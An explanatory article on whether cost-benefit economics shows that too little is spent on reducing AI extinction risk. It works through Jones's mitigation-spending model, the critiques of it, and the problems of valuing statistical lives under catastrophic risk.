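# Whether economics shows that far too little is spent on reducing AI risk

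## What the claim of underinvestment says

Many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could make the world much richer but could also end in catastrophe. The claim of underinvestment is that societies spend far too little on preventing one such catastrophe, in which advanced AI kills everyone. Several economists have reached this conclusion using cost-benefit analysis, the standard method governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing a danger. Agencies use it for road safety and pollution rules, for example. The method adds up what a safety measure costs, puts a money value on the deaths it should prevent, and recommends the measure if the value is larger than the cost.

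In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones builds a small model of how much to spend and concludes that society is very likely investing too little. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write of an "alarming underinvestment" in AI safety. The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue more broadly that the United States seriously underspends on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters taken together, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh asks why institutions would neglect such dangers.

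Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the economic models cover only extinction and leave out futures in which people survive but never recover what they had, which makes the arithmetic easier. Mitigation is anything people do at a cost to lower AI risk, such as safety research, testing, security, regulation or delay. Some of these costs never appear in a budget. If a country holds back a useful AI system for a year, it loses the output the system would have produced, and economists count that loss as spending too.

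### What it means to spend too little

Underinvestment means that one more dollar spent on mitigation would bring more than a dollar of benefit. The size of the danger alone does not show whether this is the case.

In a hypothetical country, one million people face a 1% chance that AI kills them all. Their government values each life at $10 million and is offered three safety programmes at $1 billion each, the most useful first.

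| Programme | Risk afterwards | Deaths avoided, on average | Value of those lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 0.9% | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| Second $1 billion | 0.88% | 200 | $2 billion |
| Third $1 billion | 0.875% | 50 | $0.5 billion |

The government should fund the first two programmes but not the third. It underinvests if it spends $1 billion but not if it spends $2 billion, even though the country would still face a 0.88% chance of extinction, or 8,800 deaths on average. That danger is enormous, but no available programme would reduce it by enough to justify the cost. If the third programme were the only one available, the right amount to spend would be zero. Looking only at totals can mislead, because the three programmes together cost $3 billion and bring $12.5 billion in benefits, even though the third costs $1 billion and brings only $0.5 billion.

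The $10 million in the example is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If workers accept $1,000 less a year for a job with a yearly risk of death that is lower by 1 in 10,000, their VSL is $10 million. American agencies rely mainly on such wage comparisons. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, which Shulman and Thornley cite, was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. A VSL measures how people trade money against small risks, not the value of any particular person's life.

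Willingness to pay is the most that people would give up to remove a risk, whether or not any project could remove it. In the invented country it is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person and $100 billion in total. That is more than a year's output if incomes are at the American level. Optimal spending is the amount that maximises welfare, given how spending affects the risk. With the same danger and value of life, it is $2 billion in this country, a fiftieth of willingness to pay. Only optimal spending is a guide to how much a government should spend.

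The gap between willingness to pay and optimal spending is just as wide in the serious models. In Jones's central case, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and people would give up about 60% of a year's GDP to remove that half. If he makes the spending five times less effective, willingness to pay stays the same but optimal spending falls to zero. Growiec and Prettner calculate only willingness to pay. They compare a future in which AI may turn on humanity with one in which it is certainly safe but people forgo a share of their consumption every year, and they ask how large that share could be before people would rather take the risk. The share is very large, but it is what people would give up for guaranteed safety, which no laboratory or ministry offers. Their claim of underinvestment therefore also depends on the assumption that spending makes AI safer, which their calculation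 does not establish.

Timing also matters, because the costs of prevention usually come before the benefits. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future benefits against present ones. Shulman and Thornley list American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a lower bar than extinction. Such an event would kill at least five in every nine people alive, so the measures would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27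 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year, the highest rate that federal guidance prescribes, which leaves $646 billion. A 3% rate would leave about $945 billion.

Either figure exceeds the cost, and both depend on the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley offer that number as a plausible judgement and say they lack the space to defend it fully. Their calculation also compares the package with doing nothing. If they are right about the effect, the country should buy the package and is underinvesting until it does. The best amount to spend could still be larger or smaller, and a package that covers three dangers can pass the test even if one part would fail on its own.

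### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument for underinvestment runs as follows.

1. Governments can value the lives at risk from AI in the way safety policy values other lives.
2. The risk from AI is not negligible.
3. Spending lowers that risk by enough.
4. What people lose through mitigation is smaller than what they gain from it.
5. Markets and governments do not supply the right amount of mitigation unprompted.
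6. Present spending is far below the optimum.

The likelihood of catastrophe and the effect of spending on it are empirical questions, even if the evidence is poor. With enough data, people with very different morals could agree on whether a year of work on making AI systems pursue their makers' intentions lowers the chance of disaster. Current spending is also an empirical question, closer to accounting, though someone must decide which activities count as mitigation. The optimal level of spending, against which current spending is compared, is less certain because any doubt about the earlier premises also applies to it.

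Valuing the lives is largely an ethical matter. Wage studies can show what people accept for a small extra risk to themselves, but not whether a government should apply the same figure to the death of everyone at once, or whose lives it should count. The estimates mostly count lives narrowly, which makes it harder to show that too little is spent. Jones's central case gives no weight to future generations, and Shulman and Thornley count only American lives in the calculation above. They estimate that about 80% of the benefit, roughly $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pay for itself on that basis alone.

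Comparing the losses with the gains requires both a forecast of how much growth or how many medical cures a society would forgo by holding AI back, and a value judgement about how much those gains are worth to people who are already comfortable. Economists express this judgement through risk aversion, written θ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When θ is above 1, utility, the economists' measure of how well off people are, has a ceiling, however much wealth grows. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion about how much danger faster growth could justify depends heavily on whether θ is above or below 1.

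The premise about markets and governments rests on two ideas from textbook economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. A company that releases a dangerous AI system keeps the profit but exposes everyone to the danger, and Jones sees huge externalities of this kind in the work of AI laboratories. A global public good benefits every country, whether or not it paid, and human survival is close to a pure example. Shulman and Thornley imagine a project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious figures, the United States would lose money by funding it alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost would all benefit overall. How firms and states respond to such incentives is an empirical question. How far their choices fall short of the ideal depends partly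 on whether the unborn have a stake, which is an ethical question. The lecture from the Australian Treasury treats them as stakeholders without a vote.

If the optimal level of spending is far above what societies spend, they spend too little, whatever the reason. The claim of underinvestment therefore doesn't require an account of market failure. The account is meant to answer the obvious doubt that safety can be such a good investment when societies haven't already made it.

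The first three premises also multiply. The benefit of mitigation is roughly the value of the lives, times the risk to them, times the share of that risk which the spending removes, so if any one of these is close to zero, the argument fails even if the others are large. Some disputes therefore matter much more than others. The official American range for the VSL runs from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and using the top figure instead of the bottom one multiplies the benefit by a little over two. Nobody has a comparable range for the effectiveness of mitigation, meaning how much the risk falls for a given amount of spending. Jones tries values ranging from no effect to a case where spending one year's GDP removes nearly all the avoidable risk.

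### How strong a claim

"We spend too little" can mean at least three things, and people who defend one of them often seem to be defending another.

The mildest version of the claim is that societies should spend somewhat more than they do. It is true if at least one unfunded project is worth more than it costs. Shulman and Thornley's package allows up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. Using their cautious values, and assuming the money is paid at the start, this sum would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1.5 in 100,000. The required reduction is very small, but it is also far too small to observe, so a supporter and a sceptic could argue indefinitely about whether the spending would achieve it.

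A much bolder version, from Jones, says that the right amount is at least 1% of GDP every year. He claims this for most of the cases he considers, but in about a third of his simulations the best amount is zero. In an interview with Gilson (2026), for Stanford's business school, he declined to name an exact figure but said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, some three hundred times the roughly $1 billion a year implied by Shulman and Thornley's allowance for AI. An excellent project at the smaller scale is weak evidence for spending at the larger one, because the larger scale requires mitigation to keep working long after the cheapest and best ideas are funded. But the bolder claim could be right even if estimates of present spending are much too low, because societies spending ten or twenty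 times what Shulman and Thornley's allowance implies would still be far short of 1% of GDP.

The most extreme version of the claim is that almost any price would be worth paying. Growiec and Prettner come near it when they find that, with θ above 1, a planner acting for humanity would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction. That finding concerns willingness to pay for complete safety, and they recommend substantial investment in research or, in some cases, not building the technology. A similar conclusion can follow from the belief that the loss of all future generations would outweigh nearly anything that could happen to people now alive. Shulman and Thornley object that this belief "overshoots". They argue that governments acting on it would impose extreme burdens on the present generation, with higher taxes and cuts to medical care and pensions, for minuscule reductions in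 risk, and they think no democracy would adopt such a policy or keep it. They prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly because a government can use it to decide when to stop.

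## A model of how much to spend

The figure of 1% of GDP a year comes from a model that takes only a few lines of algebra. Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI in any case, and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. AI may make people richer in the model, but spending on safety does not affect that growth.

### One choice and one risk

A single decision-maker represents the whole population. Each period lasts T years, with T set to ten in the central case. During the first period the decision-maker divides an income y between consumption, c, and mitigation, x. At the end of the period humanity either dies out or survives. If it survives, the danger from AI is over, so people stop spending on mitigation and consume everything they earn for the rest of their lives.

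The decision-maker chooses x to make the following sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises. V is the utility that people can expect from the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts it because it comes later. The central case gives no weight to people not yet born, so the only loss from extinction is the remaining years of people already alive.

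The best x is the one at which the last dollar brings exactly as much as it costs. Its cost is u′(c), the utility people lose when they consume a dollar less. Its benefit is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, −δ′(x), times the value of surviving. Setting the two equal gives what economists call the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

If the right-hand side is larger, society is underinvesting.

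Jones then rewrites the condition so that it gives a share of income. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c)·c leaves x/c on the left. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, x/c equals s/(1 − s). On the right he separates out the elasticity η, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The result is:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)·c)

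The three factors are the effectiveness of spending, the risk, and the value of life measured in years of present consumption. For a first estimate, Jones picks a low number for each. He finds it plausible that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01%, which makes the effectiveness, η, 0.01. He sets the risk at 1%. Dividing the usual value of a life, $10 million, by American consumption of about $56,000 per person gives roughly 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP.

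This estimate is weaker than it looks. In an early draft from January 2025, Jones wrote that spending at least this much was "likely optimal", but by March he had changed the phrase to "could be optimal". In slides from July 2025, he reached the same 1.8% with an elasticity ten times higher (0.1) and a risk ten times lower (0.1%). Neither pair of numbers comes from data. The algebra also has a gap, because multiplying by x means that zero spending always satisfies the new equation by making both sides zero. The rewritten formula therefore can't show whether a society should start spending at all. Answering that requires going back to the first-order condition and specifying how risk responds to spending.

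### The baseline, worked through

Jones assumes that it responds like this:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αx)

Without mitigation the risk is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. Each further dollar reduces the remaining removable risk by the same proportion, so the first dollars achieve the most. The parameter α sets how fast this risk falls. Because α is hard to interpret by itself, Jones derives it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate. The period's income is T years of GDP, so one year's GDP is 1/T of it, and α = −T·ln(1 − ξ).

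Utility from consumption c takes the standard form u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where the constant ū sets how good it is to be alive. If θ is 2, a person whose consumption halves values an extra dollar four times as much as before. The last column of the table gives the ranges used in the simulations.

| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk without mitigation | 1% | 0 to 2% |
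| φ | Share of the risk that spending can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| T | Years until the risk falls due | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| V/u′(y) | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| θ | Risk aversion | 2 | fixed |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 a year | fixed |
| W_F | Weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

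A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) asked how much risk reduction per dollar the model assumes. That depends on φ and ξ. In the baseline, according to Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He chose the values of φ and ξ for illustration, and he ends his July slides by asking what evidence there is on effectiveness.

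The value of life needs two adjustments before it goes into the equation. The catastrophe would come ten years from now, when someone who is 40 today and has 40 years left to live would have 30 left, so the value falls from 180 to 135. Discounting by 1% a year for ten years multiplies this by 0.904, which reduces it to about 122. The speed α is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93.

With income set to 1, the first-order condition becomes e^(αs) = αφδ₀ · 122 · (1 − s)². The constants on the right multiply to 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 4.23, and so:

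e^(6.93s) = 4.23(1 − s)²

The left side rises with s and the right side falls, so they cross only once. At s = 10% the left side is 2.00 and the right side is 3.43, so more spending would be worthwhile. At s = 20% they are 4.00 and 2.71, so spending is too high. They meet near 3.0 at Jones's baseline answer, which is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This spending would remove two thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction. The elasticity at that point is 0.275, more than 27 times the 0.01 in the first estimate, which is why the two answers differ so much.

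The model's estimate of how much to spend is higher because it leaves out investment and government, which makes consumption equal to GDP. In the United States, GDP per person is about $85,000, while consumption per person is $56,000. Dividing $10 million by GDP per person gives 118 years instead of 180, and solving the equation again with that ratio gives spending of about 11% of GDP.

Jones also changes the parameters one at a time.

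| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without mitigation 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without mitigation 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
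| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Risk falls due in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk falls due in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Another run, which counts one future generation, gives 29.5%. Every answer is above 5%, which Jones takes as a sign that the result is robust.

Spending falls below the baseline in both rows on the effectiveness of a year's GDP. When mitigation works badly, it is poor value, and when it works very well, less money is needed, because 12.5% of GDP removes 87% of the removable risk. Somebody who thinks safety research is extremely productive should therefore recommend spending less on it than the baseline.

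### When the best amount is zero

Each of these variations changes only one parameter, and not by much. To find where spending stops being worthwhile, we can set s to zero in the equation. The left side is then 1 and the right side is 4.23, the return on the first dollar of mitigation. If that return were below 1, even the first dollar would be wasted and the best amount to spend would be zero.

In a simpler, approximate form of the condition, Jones would spend nothing if ξ × T × willingness to pay is less than 1. Willingness to pay is about 0.6 of a year's GDP in the baseline, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Dividing either φ or ξ by five lowers the product to 0.6, and a risk of 0.1% lowers it to 0.3, so he would spend nothing in all three cases.

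The exact equation gives a break-even point for each parameter. Jones does not state them, but they follow from dividing the baseline values by 4.23 (ξ needs a logarithm). With everything else at the baseline, spending should be zero if the risk is below about 0.24%, if money can remove less than about 12% of it, if a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable part, or if a life is worth less than about $2.4 million.

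Those margins look comfortable only if one doubts a single number. If the risk, the removable share and the value of life are all half as large as in the baseline, the first dollar returns 4.23 ÷ 8, or 53 cents. A reader who is mildly sceptical of all three numbers can therefore conclude that the optimal spending is zero.

### What ten years of spending cost

The baseline answer also conflicts with the distinction between willingness to pay and optimal spending. People in the model would give up 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk. The optimal plan spends 15.8% of GDP in each of ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP in total, and removes only two thirds of that risk. People should not pay more than twice as much to remove part of the risk as they would pay to remove all of it.

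The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In the risk function, an income of 1 means ten years of output, so a year's GDP is 1/T. In the value of life, it means one year of consumption, so $10 million becomes 180. As a result, the equation counts the effect of ten years of mitigation but only about one year of sacrifice.

Counting the cost of all ten years divides the 4.23 by ten. The first dollar then returns 42 cents, and the best amount to spend at the baseline values is zero. The description in the August slides gives the same result. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person, and lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth 0.25% of $10 million, or $25,000. The first dollars do better than the average dollar in that year, but they still return less than they cost. Counting all ten years also reduces the first estimate from 1.8% to 0.18%.

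This is a check on the arithmetic of the March 2025 working paper, whose calibration Jones repeated in August. It is not a published criticism. Two economists commented on the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the American research organisation that issued it, and neither raised this point.

The case for large spending survives the correction, but it now requires a higher level of risk. With a ten-year period, each result applies to a risk ten times as high, so the threshold rises from about 0.24% to about 2.4%, and the 8.3% of GDP that Jones reports for a risk of 0.5% becomes the answer for a risk of 5%. A survey of AI researchers that he cites found median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Combined with the rest of the baseline, those estimates still imply very large spending, while the 1% that he chose as a cautious figure implies none. Readers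 who accept the 1% could object that he is also cautious about the value of survival, since he leaves out the higher incomes and longer lives that AI might bring.

### Ten million simulations

Because nobody knows the true values of the parameters, Jones also runs a Monte Carlo exercise. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain parameter from a range in which every value is equally likely, then calculates the best amount to spend given those values. It repeats this ten million times. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP across all runs. It is zero in 33.1% of runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and in between in fewer than 2%. Among the runs where it is above zero, the average is about 12%.

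The 15.8% is optimal spending under one set of assumptions, while the 8.1% is an average over many sets, a third of which call for no spending. Jones blurs the two in his conclusion, where he lists the baseline values of φ and ξ and then says that optimal spending is more than 8% of GDP. Gilson reports the average simply as "optimal spending". DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, says that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in "almost every scenario". That is true when the assumptions are varied one at a time, but it holds in about two-thirds of the simulation runs.

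The average is only half the baseline answer, even though the ranges are centred on or near the baseline values. This is partly because the removable risk is the risk multiplied by the share of it that money can remove. When both are drawn evenly from their ranges, small products are more common than large ones. About 60% of the draws give a removable risk below the baseline's 0.5%, and half give less than 0.37%. Large draws don't make up for the small ones, because raising the risk from 1% to 2% adds 7.4 points of GDP to the best spending, while lowering it from 1% to 0.5% subtracts 7.5. Varying ξ also lowers the average, since spending is lower at both ends of its range.

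The choice of range matters even more. When Jones lets the risk run up to 10% instead of 2%, average spending rises from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP, the share of runs with zero spending falls to 12.8%, and spending is at least 1% in 86.5% of runs. He widens the range without new evidence. A sceptic could just as easily draw the risk from between 0 and 0.2%. With the other parameters at their baseline values, every draw would then be below the 0.24% threshold, and spending would be zero in every run. The 65.1% is therefore the share of runs, under one chosen set of assumptions, in which a society should spend at least 1% of GDP, not the probability that it should.

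The average also isn't what a government should spend when it doesn't know which assumptions are true. The government has to choose one sum, and the best choice is the sum whose last dollar pays for itself on average across all the runs. With Jones's ranges and equations, a rough calculation puts that sum near 10% of GDP. If the calculation counts the cost of every year, however, the first dollar returns only about 52 cents on average and the best sum is zero. More than four fifths of the separate runs would then also give zero.

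### The discussants

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at an NBER meeting in July 2025. In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions nearly every part of its set-up. He compares its first estimate, which implies spending about $1,000 per person each year, with its baseline, which implies about $14,000. He puts two question marks over the elasticity of 0.01 used for the smaller estimate.

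Lashkari's most damaging question is whether people can buy safety separately from AI itself. In the model, mitigation lowers the risk without affecting income growth. He points out that most of the measures proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2024 would also affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, goes further, writing in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically. Jones's own list of possible strategies, in the August slides, starts with slowing down and focusing on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research. If mitigation means measures like these, people also give up growth and cures, and the model sets that loss to zero.

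Lashkari also doubts that the problem should be modelled as a single decision with known probabilities. He suggests letting society choose again in each period, after seeing how AI has turned out so far. That could favour waiting, because a government could spend more once it knew more, but it could also favour early spending if safety research takes years to produce results. He also raises ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. An ambiguity-averse decision-maker chooses whatever works best under the worst plausible probabilities. This caution raises spending when only the size of the risk is uncertain. When the effectiveness of spending is uncertain too, the worst plausible case is one in which the danger is high and spending does nothing to reduce it, so the cautious choice is to spend nothing.

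The model takes the risk as an input and does not explain it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes Jones and similar work for assuming that a superintelligence with aims its makers did not intend would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. This criticism doesn't show that 1% is too high, but it means the model's conclusions can be no more reliable than the estimate of risk it uses.

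The economist Judith Chevalier is more sympathetic in *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), her comment in the NBER volume that contains Jones's chapter. She finds it hard to dispute that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but she questions whether societies value protection from extinction as highly as the model assumes. She tests this on asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

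The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an impact that would destroy all or much of the country at about 2.4 in a million. This combines the chance of an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation (1 in 700,000) with the chance that a smaller "city-killer" arrives (1 in 20,000) and hits the 2% of the earth's surface that the country covers. She guesses that the programme has halved the danger. Over ten years, that would reduce the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, saving about 4,100 American lives on average in a population of 340 million. She sets the cost, generously, at $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people ten years from now.

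Chevalier reasons that Americans would have spent far more if they valued those lives at $7.5 million each. Her calculation assumes that every dollar buys the same amount of safety. If the most cost-effective measures came first, the last dollar bought less safety than the average dollar, and Americans implicitly valued a life at more than $0.75 million. She acknowledges this, but still thinks that spending is low by the usual standard. The public doesn't seem to object to the programme, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. She suggests that spending may be low because people really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or because they can't judge very small probabilities. She expects such judgements to be even harder for AI because nobody can measure the danger. She adds that deflecting an asteroid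 also protects countries that don't pay for it.

If people really value a life at only $0.75 million, that is well below the break-even point of $2.4 million, and optimal spending in the baseline would be zero even with Jones's own treatment of costs. But if the public has misjudged a small risk, its neglect of asteroids is another example of underinvestment and no reason to put a lower value on life. The asteroid budget can't show which explanation is correct, and Chevalier accepts that the model may be right about what societies ought to spend.

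Jones does not appear to have published a reply. In his latest slides, Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he keeps the $10 million value. He concedes that the simple calculation from it "ignores the 'effectiveness' of mitigation" and refers to the paper for that. He now calls spending $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of American GDP, "easy to justify". That is well below the 1% in the paper's abstract.

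A smaller programme of $100 billion a year would cost about $2,900 per American over ten years. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme would need to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.03 percentage points to pay for itself, or about 0.04 points with the lower value that Jones gives to lives ten years from now. Under his baseline risk function, that much money lowers the risk by about 0.01 points. To break even, the first $100 billion a year would have to reduce the risk three or four times as effectively as in the baseline, or the danger would have to be three or four times as great.

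## What a life is worth when everyone is at risk

To get each result, Jones multiplies a risk of death by about $10 million per life. Economists got figures of that size by studying small, everyday dangers that kill people one at a time. A 1% chance that AI kills everybody is a hundred times larger than the risks in a typical study, and it threatens the whole population at once.

### Where the figure comes from

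Economists estimate what people pay for a little extra safety in three main ways. They compare wages in dangerous jobs with wages in safer but otherwise similar ones, they study what people spend on bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, and they survey people about how much they would pay to cut their risk of dying this year, often by 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley note that European agencies tend to use surveys and American agencies tend to use wages.

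Wages don't show how workers value risk if the workers don't know how dangerous a job is or have no other offer, and people answering a survey aren't spending real money. Estimates vary as a result. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, report that most estimates of the VSL fall between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime income or consumption, with an average of about 7. One study they cite, based on airbag rules and used-car prices, gives $9 million to $11 million, while another, based on soldiers' decisions to re-enlist, gives $3 million to $4 million.

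The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, gives a figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up steadily from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase comes from adjustments for prices and real incomes, not from new evidence about how people value safety, and the department still uses the method it adopted in 2013. If Jones used $14.2 million instead of $10 million, the benefit of every reduction in risk would be 42% larger.

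American agencies generally use the same value of a life for people of all ages. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission began to value children's lives at twice the adult rate. It dropped the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, a summary of the official notice.

For someone whose risk of death is close to zero, Martin and Pindyck express the VSL as:

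VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) / u′(w)

Here w is the person's wealth, u(w) is their utility if they live, and v(w) is the utility society gets from the same wealth if they die and it passes to somebody else. The numerator is the loss from a death, and dividing it by u′(w), the utility of one more dollar, converts that loss into dollars. This works only for small payments, because a person who gives up a large part of their wealth values each remaining dollar more.

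### When the bill exceeds a year's income

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American's annual income.

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, show how to correct the calculation. They first compute the simple answer, α, as a multiple of one year's consumption. If people have to pay everything within that year, the share of consumption they would really give up is:

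1 − [1 + (θ − 1)α]^(1/(1 − θ))

When risk aversion θ is 2, this simplifies to α/(1 + α), which can approach 1 but never reach it. The formula gives these results for a life worth $10 million and consumption of $56,000.

| Risk of death removed | Simple answer | Corrected answer | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $980 | $9.8 million |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $8,500 | $8.5 million |
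| 1% | $100,000 | $36,000 | $3.6 million |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $53,000 | $0.5 million |

For risks of the size that wage studies examine, the correction is trivial. At a 1% risk it removes almost two thirds of the value, and at 10%, the median estimate in some surveys of AI researchers, it removes about 95%. Similarly, a study using health and insurance data on about 8,000 people estimated the VSL at $8.4 million, but the most that people would pay to avoid certain death, which is limited by what they have, at only $447,000. Martin and Pindyck cite this study but suggest the opposite, that people might pay much more than the VSL to escape certain death.

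The correction is too severe if people can spread the payment. Over ten years, the $100,000 becomes $10,000 a year, for which the table gives a corrected value of $8,500, or about $85,000 in total. Hall and colleagues make a similar point about a society that spreads the loss of consumption over several years by cutting investment first. What people would give up to remove a 1% risk therefore depends heavily on how quickly they must pay. The 60% of a year's GDP that people in Jones's model would pay to remove half of the risk is also uncorrected. If they had to pay it in one year, the corrected figure would be 37.5%.

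A related problem arises when economists add up the value of every life in a country. Martin and Pindyck calculate that, at the usual VSL, the American population is worth about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the roughly $800 trillion present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. They conclude that adding up individual values overstates what society would pay when large numbers of lives are at stake.

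All of this weakens the claim that almost any price is worth paying, but it weakens the case for a modest programme much less. People who pay the first dollar for mitigation still have all their other dollars, so they lose only the usual amount of utility by giving it up. A modest programme would also reduce risk only slightly. Shulman and Thornley's package, for instance, would lower each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points. Even if everyone paid for this reduction in a single year, the correction would lower its value by only about 6% at a VSL of $7 million.

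### Dying together

A hazard that is certain to kill 3.4 million Americans in separate accidents causes the same number of deaths, on average, as one with a 1% chance of killing all 340 million at once. Standard practice therefore values removing either hazard at $34 trillion, before any correction for income.

There is a good argument for valuing individual and shared risks alike. The VSL measures what people pay to reduce their own risk, and a 1% chance of dying is as dangerous to the person who faces it whether or not others would die too. People also care about each other, but the US Environmental Protection Agency leaves out much of this concern, for a reason Shulman and Thornley explain. Someone who cares about their neighbours is glad when those neighbours become safer but sorry that they have to pay for it. If the agency counted only the first feeling, it would lead everyone to pay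 for more safety than they want.

The case for treating extinction as worse than individual deaths starts with the loss of heirs. Workers who accept a dangerous job know that if they die, their families will probably live on and inherit their savings. Martin and Pindyck allow for this in v(w), the value of wealth after its owner's death. If everyone dies, nobody inherits, so v(w) falls and the loss from each death is larger than wage studies suggest. Nobody seems to have measured how much larger.

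In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh argues that extinction differs from other disasters because nobody can recover from it. He adds up the utility of all future years, multiplying each year's utility by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. After a war or a depression, consumption falls and later recovers, but after extinction every later year adds nothing to the total. Most of those years would belong to people not yet born, and how much those people should count is a separate ethical question. If they count for nothing, Leigh's argument rests mainly on the disappointment of living people who want their children, work and culture to outlast them.

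It is hard to tell how much the public values preventing extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's. Respondents were making moral judgements without having to pay anything, and their answers changed greatly with the wording. Chevalier's comparison with asteroid defence, which people do have to pay for, suggests a value far below the usual VSL.

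The manner of death may also matter. British and American authorities have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley would do the same for nuclear winter and engineered plagues. AI could kill people in many ways, some of them quick, so it is unclear whether the same adjustment should apply. The plain VSL is a reasonable convention for the deaths of people now alive, but some arguments for changing it would raise it and others would lower it.

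### American lives and everyone else's

If an AI killed everyone, a calculation that counts only Americans would leave out about 96% of the victims. Including the others requires a value for lives in countries where people earn much less. Wijnen, Dahdah and Pkhikidze (2025) note in *The value of a statistical life in the context of road safety* that many countries, especially poorer ones, have no estimates of their own. Analysts usually adjust a figure from another country.

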